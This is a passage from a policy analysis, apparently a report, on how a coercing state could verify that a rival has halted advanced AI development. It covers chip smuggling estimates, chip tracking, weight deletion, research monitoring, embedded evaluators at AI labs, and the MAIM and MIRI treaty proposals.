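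The number of chips needed to train a given model has been falling quickly. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. Chips also become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year, so a 10 MW building that held 10,000 H100-equivalents could hold about 25,000 with chips two years newer. A search that was adequate when the halt began could therefore be inadequate two years later, even if the target had hidden nothing more.

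### What smuggling into China shows

Smugglers have already evaded one government's attempt to control where AI chips go. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

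The researchers estimated the quantity of smuggled chips at both ends of the trade. At the export end, they added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips and got almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for most of this total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Journalists found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The researchers discounted the total for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, and arrived at a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

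For the second estimate, they multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, taking both figures from journalists' reports. After allowing for chips that never passed through a dealer, they arrived at a median of 700,000 chips. They then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the first because it relied on specific cases.

The final range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. The researchers' central guess is 25%, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, but they consider anything from 10% to 80% plausible. A coercer trying to estimate hidden compute from the few secret sites it had found would have the same difficulty.

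Most smuggled chips are probably not in secret facilities. Selling them is legal inside China, so dealers advertise them and reporters can count the dealers. If China agreed to a halt, it could order the owners to declare them. But the estimate shows that hundreds of thousands of chips can disappear from the seller's records. A secret government project would not advertise for customers, so counting dealers would not reveal it.

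### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors should mainly track chips, because small data centres are too easy to hide. A site with 5,000 H100s uses about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and twenty such sites would contain 100,000 chips. Developers are getting better at training a model across separate sites, and Scher and Thiergart think a state would gladly pay 30% more to train this way if it avoided detection. Supplying the power is also feasible. They count about 500 existing data centres above 10 MW, and at least 100 American naval reactors that each produce tens of megawatts or more.

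Searching buildings is also intrusive. More than 80% of data centres' electricity goes to work other than AI, and some data centres run classified government networks. Inspectors who followed chips could leave most of these buildings alone, which would reduce the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. The chips come from fewer than 20 factories, so inspectors could count them on the production line, follow them to a declared building and install cameras there to check that they stayed.

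This would work much better for new chips than for those already in use, which inspectors could find only through owners' declarations and sales records. Scher and Thiergart urged governments to start tracking existing chips early, including H100 resales throughout 2025. According to Epoch AI, smugglers had probably moved several hundred thousand H100-equivalents into China by the end of that year.

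Two published guesses suggest how many AI chips would stay hidden after a determined search. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the United States and China could together find 98.5% of existing chips, mostly by locating giant data centres and then tracing the rest through customer records. The missing 1.5% would have been about 300,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that would bring existing chips under monitoring. A MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape, but admits that nobody knows, and expects the number to fall as hidden chips wear out.

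Both guesses assume that the governments concerned have agreed to a halt and opened their companies' records. A target complying only because of a threat might disclose less.

### Witnesses and surprise inspections

Insiders may reveal chips or projects that satellites miss. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, partly because inspectors can use them to check almost any claim. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers a project scattered across sites too small for the draft treaty to cover. Such a project would need tens of thousands of sites, and its operators could not be sure that all the technicians visiting each site would keep quiet.

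A government could instead use twenty warehouses, with a much smaller staff that its security service could select and watch. Even the Soviet biological weapons programme, which had a far larger staff, went more than fourteen years without a senior defector. Some people might report a secret AGI project because they thought it was dangerous, even if this risked an attack on their own country, but a coercer could hardly rely on that.

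Intelligence agencies can also use suppliers' records. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so these records may show deliveries to an address with no declared site. They also suggest looking for implausible claims about spending, such as an AI company saying it used $1 billion of computing power on weather simulations. Intercepted communications would help less, because most of the distinctive network traffic in a training run stays inside the building.

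Any of these leads could justify a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. Random visits can also help, especially if the target has divided its project among several buildings, which makes each site harder to recognise but gives inspectors more chances to find one. Suppose satellite pictures and electricity records leave 1,000 buildings that might contain AI chips, and inspectors have time to visit 100. They have a 10% chance of finding the project if it is all in one building, and an 88% chance of entering at least one of its buildings if it occupies 20.

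This advantage disappears if the sites are small enough to resemble supermarkets. With 100,000 candidate buildings, the same 100 visits would have only a 2% chance of finding any of the 20 sites. The calculation also assumes that operators cannot move the chips before inspectors arrive. They could fit a few racks in a lorry, but it would be much harder to remove the cooling plant for 10,000 chips in a night.

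### What a hidden project could train

To estimate the size of a training run, multiply the number of chips by their speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice, and the number of seconds they run. In the calculations most common in model training, an H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. If 100,000 of them achieved 40% of that for 100 days, the total would be

100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP

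That figure is for 16-bit calculations. H100s work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use, so the total could be about 6.8 × 10^26.

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A hidden project with 100,000 H100-equivalents could match that run in a few months. The computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, so developers may have done larger runs since then without publishing the figures.

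The same calculation gives a sense of what the estimates of hidden compute would mean:

| Hidden compute (H100-equivalents) | Why this size | FLOP in 100 days, at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Approximate limit of satellite detection, and the low end of the MIRI researcher's guess | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| 100,000 | A single site this large would be difficult to conceal | 3.4 × 10^26 |
| 300,000 | 1.5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 | 1.0 × 10^27 |
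| 500,000 | The high end of the MIRI researcher's guess | 1.7 × 10^27 |

Even the smallest of these is substantial. According to Epoch AI, the original GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra were among the first models known to have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Training on 10,000 chips would pass that total in about a month. If training efficiency has kept tripling each year, a run of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 could achieve as much as one 27 times larger in 2023.

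Whether such a run would break the halt depends on where the negotiators set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals with fixed limits on training compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would reach the lowest limit in three days and the highest in about eight years.

One training run is also only part of what an AGI project needs. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power for research, training and serving customers, according to Epoch AI. That would be about two to three million H100-equivalents. If the target still needed a year of work on that scale, it would take 20 to 30 years with 100,000 H100-equivalents. But if its researchers tripled the efficiency of their methods every year, they could finish in about three years.

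A coercer's tolerance for hidden chips therefore depends heavily on what it thinks its rival's researchers could still discover. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. This might reassure a coercer whose rival was far from AGI, but one that thought its rival was a year away would have reason to doubt that the calculation applied, particularly if the rival had kept a copy of its best model.

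No technical study can settle how much risk to accept. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the two sides in the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks proposed different numbers of inspections, and both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should tolerate. The two sides eventually left underground tests, the hardest kind to verify, out of the treaty. A coercer could similarly ban only AI projects large enough to detect, but it would then have to accept that the rival might run a smaller one.

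### The United States and China as targets

Most of these studies assume that governments share records or that the searcher has excellent intelligence. A state that is behind in AI may have neither advantage. It would first rely on public information, which is far more plentiful for some targets than for others.

If the United States were the target, a coercer such as China could learn a great deal about American data centres without any help, from building permits, company announcements, local news stories and regular commercial satellite images. But Nvidia is an American company, so the American government would have to give the coercer access to Nvidia's customer records, and the coercer would have to trust that nobody had altered them. TSMC's records might show how many processors it had made for Nvidia, but not necessarily where Nvidia's customers had installed them.

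The size of the American industry adds to the difficulty. If the country had ten million H100-equivalents, an honest 1% error in its declaration would amount to 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough for the training run in the example. Inspectors would probably also want to visit military sites with their own power supplies, and the United States would be especially reluctant to open those to the state threatening it.

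China would have fewer chips to account for. If the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are a third of its total, it had about two million at the end of 2025, and a hidden project of 100,000 would have used 5% of them. If the United States had fallen behind and become the coercer, it would be unusually well placed to search for such a project, because it has large intelligence services and could order Nvidia to produce its sales records. But those records would not show where the smuggled chips had gone or cover the chips that Huawei and other Chinese companies make.

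Outsiders can still find China's largest sites. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite pictures and public documents to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the campus's current capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents and its computers' power use at 170 MW. That is about twice as much electricity per H100-equivalent as Koopmanschap and Barten assume for Nvidia's chips. A secret site with 10,000 H100-equivalents of similar Huawei chips would need about 21 MW and more cooling than one with Nvidia chips, so satellites would be more likely to find it. Huawei's total output is also small. Epoch AI projects that even if the company smuggled in ten times as much usable high-speed memory as China's domestic supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

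The smuggled Nvidia chips would be better suited to a secret project. They use less electricity for the same work, and Epoch AI estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models. An American search would therefore be least reliable for the chips most useful to a secret Chinese project.

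## Technical studies of AI research and copied models

Even if a search found every hidden chip, the target would still have its trained models, the code and data that produced them, and researchers who could do the work again.

### Proving that a model is gone

A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about a terabyte at one byte each. That fits on a portable drive, and a 10-gigabit network link can copy it in about 13 minutes. Developers routinely make many copies, because every data centre that serves customers needs one and engineers keep backups.

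Inspectors who watch a target destroy its drives cannot tell whether copies exist elsewhere, so they need a complete list of copies, which comes from the target. Suppose the list has 200 copies, and the inspectors are 99% sure of each one that the target destroyed it and had not duplicated it elsewhere. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. If they are 99.9% sure of each copy, the chance falls to 18%, which is still above the 10% chance of a hidden project that the coercer in the earlier bargaining example would tolerate.

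The target may not know how many copies exist either. In a MIRI paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) doubts that AI companies' security could withstand well-resourced state attackers. The coercer might be one of those attackers. If it had already stolen the weights, it would gain a great deal if the target deleted its own, and a target that suspected the theft would have good reason to keep a copy.

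Nobody can withdraw a model once its developer has published the weights, because anyone may have downloaded them. Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 are both public. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) chose them for a study of AI research partly because their developers had described the training in detail, so the training methods are public too. Scher thinks that what outsiders can learn from the open-source community is perhaps several months behind the frontier. If public models lag by about as much, a target that honestly deleted its best model could start again from a public one and lose only those months.

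### How long it would take to resume

A target that has kept everything can be training again within days. If it really has deleted the weights but kept the rest, it has to repeat the training run, which takes

days = FLOP in the run ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per chip per day)

On the assumptions used earlier for an H100 (16-bit arithmetic at 40% of full speed), one chip performs about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day. The largest run on Epoch AI's list used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and repeating it would take:

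| H100-equivalents available | Time to repeat the run |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 15 days |
| 100,000 | 5 months |
| 10,000 | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 40 years |

These times leave out failed runs, repairs and later rounds of training, though 8-bit arithmetic would halve the times. With a million chips, deleting the weights sets the target back about two weeks. Removing 99% of the chips as well adds four years. The coercer can also verify the removal by watching the target crush the chips or ship them abroad, much as the United States could watch Libya's centrifuges leave for Tennessee.

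A cautious coercer would have to assume that the weights had survived. Removing chips would still help, because the target needs chips to train a better model. If the next model took ten times as much computation, training it would take four years on 100,000 chips and forty years on 10,000.

Cutting a stock of a million chips to 100,000 would destroy $27 billion of hardware, at $30,000 a chip, and end most of the services that ran on it. The delay would last only until the target bought or made replacements, so inspectors would have to watch imports and chip factories for as long as the halt continued.

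Better training methods also shorten the delay. If training efficiency keeps tripling each year, the run in the table will need only a ninth as much computation after two years. A target with 10,000 chips could then repeat it in about five months instead of four years. The coercer therefore has to worry about research even after it has limited the target's chips.

### What researchers can discover with a few chips

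Barnett listed 36 improvements that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in the main stage of training, and estimated the computing used to develop each from the paper that introduced it. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. Eight H100s fit in one server and draw about 8 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Scher considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable.

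The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is on the list. Its inventors trained every model in their 2017 paper on a single machine with eight chips of the time. The experiments used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in a little over a day. Nine of the 36 improvements needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of getting the same mathematical result, so researchers could test them without training a model. Some of the nine did need many chips for a short time.

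Barnett counted only experiments reported in the original papers, so the count leaves out failed attempts, later tests on bigger models and anything companies have kept secret. The hardware used for a typical innovation has also roughly doubled each year. On that trend, the median would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028, which would need a building with its own cooling plant rather than a single server. But researchers with few chips would use them more carefully than those in the study did.

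*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) is more reassuring for a coercer, although it was not written as a reply to Barnett. Earlier research had found that better methods made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern features from small models, measured how much extra computation each removal required, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Estimates from other papers brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

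Most of the missing gain seems to come from improvements that are worth more in larger models. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the older design it replaced when the models had an easy target, and 29 times as efficient when the target was harder. The advantage grows to 352 times when extrapolated to the training runs of 2023. They infer that the best ideas may look modest in small experiments, so a limit on computing would make them harder to discover as well as to use.

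The Transformer therefore supports both papers. A secret laboratory could have invented it with a few chips, but would have seen only a small part of its value and might have preferred another idea that did well in small tests but badly in large ones.

This finding relies on a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters. The study also stops in 2023, before developers put so much effort into reinforcement learning. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another reason for caution. Researchers may have found methods that favour large models because they had more computing every year. If computing stopped growing, they would probably look for methods that suited the amount they had.

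A hundredfold gain in efficiency over eleven years averages about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, the target with 10,000 chips would need 21 months to repeat the training run after two years of secret research, compared with five months if efficiency had tripled annually. Even 1.5 times a year may be too fast for one small laboratory, because it reflects the work of the whole field. Secret research would still produce untested ideas, all of which the target could try at scale as soon as it resumed.

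### Ways to check on researchers

Scher examines how governments could verify compliance with the research restrictions in MIRI's draft treaty, which would also restrict chips. Scher does not settle which research to ban, but lists 28 methods, some of which are closer to prevention than to verification.

| Purpose | Methods | Examples | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations, lie detectors | Mostly established practice, though nobody has shown that lie detectors are reliable |
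| Watching declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, signed statements from staff, approval of research plans | Signed statements are simple, automated review needs more work |
| Watching declared chips | 5 | Checking training code for new methods, scanning what users ask models to do | Mostly needs substantial research |
| Keeping capable models and methods from spreading | 3 | Limits on models that can do AI research, better security for weights and methods | Nobody can yet put a reliable upper limit on what a model can do |

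None of the 28 would prove that the target had deleted a model.

The methods that a coercer could use immediately vary in how well they are likely to work. Signed statements from several employees cost little to collect, but Scher expects them to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary, and a government hiding an AGI project would be one. Scher ranks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the most effective ways to find a covert project. The American financial regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards, with asylum for the informant's family. A state under threat of attack would see such rewards as its enemy bribing its scientists, though a treaty partner might accept them.

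Search warrants have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, though no member has ever demanded one.

Checking the code of declared training runs is less developed, but it directly addresses a secret laboratory's need to test ideas at scale. A laboratory with a few dozen chips would be tempted to try its discoveries on large, monitored clusters. Reviewers who compared each run with known methods could spot an unfamiliar technique and ask where it came from. This would suit a partial halt that still allowed some training, but it would not help against a secret laboratory with its own large data centre.

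### Few researchers, and AI systems that could replace them

People are easier to count than ideas, though Scher cites estimates of the relevant workforce that range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable because few people have the skills to advance the frontier.

If there were 20,000 such people, 200 interviewers who each saw two a day could question all of them in 50 working days. A government that employed 300 of them on a secret project would have to keep all 300 lying consistently or explain where they had gone. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct by the inspectors. Under an ultimatum, that would put an official of the suspected government in the room, so the researchers might not speak very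 frankly.

Scher also guesses that criminalizing the research would cut the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its previous level. That seems plausible for companies and universities, which mostly obey the law, but the estimate doesn't apply to a government that bans the research in public and continues it in secret.

A simple model gives a sense of what limiting researchers is worth. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

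software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Suppose a hidden project has 4% of the computing that a leading developer uses for research. With all of that developer's researchers, it would progress at 23% of the developer's speed and need a little over four years to do a year's work. With 5% of the researchers, it would need 22 years. If AI systems then made each remaining researcher twenty times as productive, the project would again need about four years, and the interviews would have achieved very little. The formula is much less reliable this far from normal conditions, and the AI systems would use some of the hidden chips that the project needed for experiments. But the example shows why a coercer would want to know how much research AI systems can already do.

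The fullest evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic from the inside, and Lorica (2026) summarises the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models.

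Tadepalli argues that the 80% figure is too high. A company whose researchers become more productive will buy more computing to test their ideas, and counting that extra computing brings AI's share below half. If so, restricting research computing would slow an automated laboratory more than METR's figure suggests. That would make a verifiable halt more feasible, since inspectors can at least look for chips.

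Other measures also show that AI is doing much of the work. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Coding is only part of research, but Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Not all of Kwa's colleagues agree. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. However, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, says that AI systems are doing a growing share of development but cannot yet design and build a successor on their own.

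In the example, doubling the productivity of the hidden project's few researchers cuts its 22 years to about 15. That is still a long time, but the productivity multiplier is rising. A coercer deciding whether a halt will last ten years has to guess how high the multiplier would be by the end, when the target's best models may have stopped improving but the secret copies will have been in use throughout.

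Automation also removes most of the traces that investigators look for, such as salaries, travel records and former colleagues who notice that a researcher has disappeared. Scher points out that monitoring AI systems closely would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. This is useful in declared data centres, but nobody would be monitoring the systems in secret ones. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because once models can do the research, a project needs only computing power. A surviving copy of the weights would then matter much more, since it would do the project's research as well as save months of training.

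### Outsiders inside AI companies

Scher lists resident auditors among the methods for declared organisations, and American nuclear power stations have had full-time government inspectors since 1978. AI companies have recently begun something similar voluntarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff would have employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside groups in November.

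These arrangements show that outsiders can work among a developer's staff and examine unreleased models while the company keeps control of its secrets. Anthropic says it cannot publish all safety-relevant information because some is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so the evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. An auditor inside a halted laboratory could also review confidential evidence and publish conclusions.

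However, a hostile government might not accept conclusions without evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Giving the full evidence to a coercer that is behind in AI would help it catch up, but withholding it would force the coercer to take the auditors' word on a matter over which it was prepared to go to war. METR also reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain.

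OpenAI's terms for its assessors are tighter. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who complained that the assessors had narrow scopes and that none could read the company's internal messages. Only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. Staff at one of the groups, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and is not on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

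Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Auditors in a halted laboratory would want that right too, since a government's repeated refusals to confirm what its scientists said would give the coercer useful information.

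Time is also a problem. METR needed eleven weeks to assess one willing company, longer than the ultimatum's sixty days. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives six people four months for its pilot. Deciding whether a laboratory has closed should be quicker than measuring how fast it is working, but the auditors would have to cover every laboratory in the country and would see only those the target had declared. Neither of the evaluated companies invited its evaluators to search for projects it denied having.

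### Why the threat might stay in place

A target can show that its declared chips are switched off, destroyed or exported. With auditors and enough time, it could also give fair evidence that its known laboratories had stopped their research. It cannot show that it has deleted every copy of a model, that no small group is still working somewhere, or that its scientists have forgotten what they know. At most, it can make any hidden copies, secret research and remaining knowledge slower to exploit, mainly by giving up chips.

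That affects how the coercer behaves after the target complies. To stop a restart, it needs

time to detect + time to decide + time to strike < resumption time

If inspectors visit monthly, the coercer's government takes two weeks to decide and its forces need a week to prepare, the coercer could take up to 51 days to respond to a restart. A target that has deleted its weights but kept a million chips could repeat its last training run in 15 days. The coercer would want continuous monitoring, missiles already in range and generals with authority to fire, all of which make a mistaken attack more likely. If the target had only 100,000 chips left, the same training run would take five months, and the coercer could bring its forces home.

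Giving up chips can therefore make the target safer from a nervous coercer. But the target would lose the protection that Iran had against a dishonest coercer, because it could no longer respond to a broken promise by resuming its program.

The coercer would have trouble saying when the danger had ended, since the surviving copies and the knowledge do not expire. It could keep threatening to attack if the target restarted, which in Schelling's terms would be deterrence. Each year without an attack would give the target more reason to believe the coercer's promise not to attack if it complied.

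But each year also brings new chances of a false alarm. If the chance of a mistaken attack were 1% a year, the cumulative chance would pass 10% in the eleventh year. In the earlier bargaining example, 10% was enough to make defying the demand the better choice for the target.

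## Proposals for enforced or mutual limits on advanced AI

Strategists who want states to limit advanced AI have written much more about how to threaten an AI project than about how its owner could get the threat lifted. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed the best-known scheme, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They expect that no major power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rivals would sabotage a project to build it before the work was finished, and a state that foresaw this would have less reason to start.

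### What would spare a target from sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of attacks. It starts with spying on developers' messages and moves to covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders corrupt a training run or make chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then missile strikes, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. They think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. They want both sides to know the ladder in advance, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a wider war.

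*Superintelligence Strategy* is vaguer about how a state could avoid escalating sabotage by its rivals. The paper most wants to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. A prudent state would avoid that, admit inspectors, and leave its data centres unfortified and far from cities. Inspections would help rivals spare data centres that merely serve consumers. But the proposal includes no pledge by rivals to refrain from sabotage in return. A state can expect sabotage if any rival believes that its project poses an unacceptable risk, so its safety depends on the judgment of whichever rival is most easily alarmed.

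A promise not to engage in covert sabotage would also be much harder to check than a promise not to fire missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps attackers hide sabotage. If a state accepted limits and then suffered a string of failures, it could not easily tell whether bad luck or sabotage had caused them.

Three RAND researchers raised a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). A state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having it sabotaged, because the programme is gone either way. In the earlier bargaining model, complying is worthwhile only if (t − a) × P > V, where P is the harm from punishment and V is the value of what the target gives up. If sabotage destroys the programme and nothing else, P equals V, and the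 condition can never hold. With the earlier values of t = 0.3 and a = 0.05, the harm from punishment would have to be more than four times the value of what the target gives up.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a rival keeps racing, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and might choose less dangerous methods. The second point is more persuasive, because a state that gave up only fully automated research would lose far less than one that halted all frontier development. But inspectors would then have to judge how much of a laboratory's research was automated. AI systems already do a large share of that work at the leading developers, and the human share could shrink for years without any single step clearly breaching the limit.

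### Whether rivals could see enough

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China could watch each other well enough to know when sabotage was justified. Chips and data centres are the easiest to see, but progress also comes from better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost much less to develop than American frontier models. A breakthrough might come faster than intelligence agencies could report it, and from any of a dozen or more American laboratories. Spies looking for a breakthrough could also steal it, so a state would have trouble telling whether its rival was monitoring it or trying to catch up.

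Arnold worries that Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistakenly conclude that it was racing to build AGI, or might miss a new model design. A government with ambiguous evidence can wait or attack, and waiting looks more dangerous if it thinks its rival faces the same choice. Even a state that had halted AGI development would produce ambiguous evidence, since it would still buy chips to run its existing models.

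David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (MIRI, 2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. There must be a red line that a state has to cross to do the forbidden thing, and its rival must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The rival must be believably both able and willing to carry out its threat. The punishment must outweigh the gain, and the threatened state must respond to incentives.

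Abecassis thinks MAIM struggles with most of these. Automated research comes so late in the development of superintelligence that rivals would have little time to react. Sabotage would probably only delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the crisis games Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players often covertly sabotage each other's projects while both projects continue. That outcome would also undermine assurance, because a state that expects sabotage whether or not it stops gains nothing by stopping.

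Inspections and the threat of sabotage also depend on each other. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but MIRI replies that a rival needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The sixty-day ultimatum partly avoids this problem, because the coercer could easily observe a refusal to admit inspectors and punish it. But if the inspectors are admitted and find nothing, the coercer still has to work out whether to carry out the threat.

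None of the seven conditions requires the target to believe it will be spared punishment if it complies, although Schelling thought every threat needed that promise. Abecassis mentions "credible assurances" only at the end, as a topic to study alongside ways of sharing AI's benefits. The remedy Abecassis proposes is to draw the red line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. Rivals could monitor compliance far more easily, but the target would have to give up much more to comply.

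Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, but have never said how destructive it would have to be. Still, nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Laws likewise rely on imprecise words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond, and they want governments to keep clarifying their red lines in regular talks.

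This argument supports deterrence well, but it is weaker support for a demand to stop. A state can comply with a vague rule against interfering with a power grid by leaving the grid alone, but a state that has to dismantle part of its AI industry needs to know how much it must dismantle. Courts decide what "reasonable" means in law, whereas the target would have to rely on the coercer's interpretation of the demand.

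Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that states will not hurry to build verification systems without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage gives them one. That may be true when two governments can each sabotage the other. They compare MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. That example is less encouraging, because Iran let inspectors see less after the bombing than before it.

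### A treaty that permits force

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives much more precise rules for when force may start and when it must stop. The United States and China would lead the agreement and accept its limits themselves. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored building. Companies could keep running existing models, so members would give up less than in a complete shutdown. The limits might last for decades, until researchers had learned to build superintelligence safely.

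A member that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search anyone leaving. They could probably stop a lorry full of chips, though a storage drive would be harder to find. But the treaty's executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

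The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. In the earlier example of a project spread over 20 of 1,000 suspicious buildings, inspecting 20 buildings instead of 100 would reduce the chance of finding any part of the project from 88% to about 33%.

Using force would require less agreement than inspecting a site. A member could act on "credible evidence" that a state was developing superintelligence or was about to. It could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres, normally after trying sanctions and diplomacy. The council would review the attack afterwards. A member that failed to get an inspection approved could therefore still bomb the site if it thought its evidence was good enough. The drafters hope that quick answers would persuade members to wait, so they give an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain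 itself.

The draft gives a target more assurance than MAIM does. An attacker would have to announce its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping. It could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. It would have to stop once the coalition certified that the forbidden work had ended, or once the target had verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips. These rules address fears that Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi had. However, only the council could discipline an attacker that broke the rules, and the members best able to attack would sit on the council.

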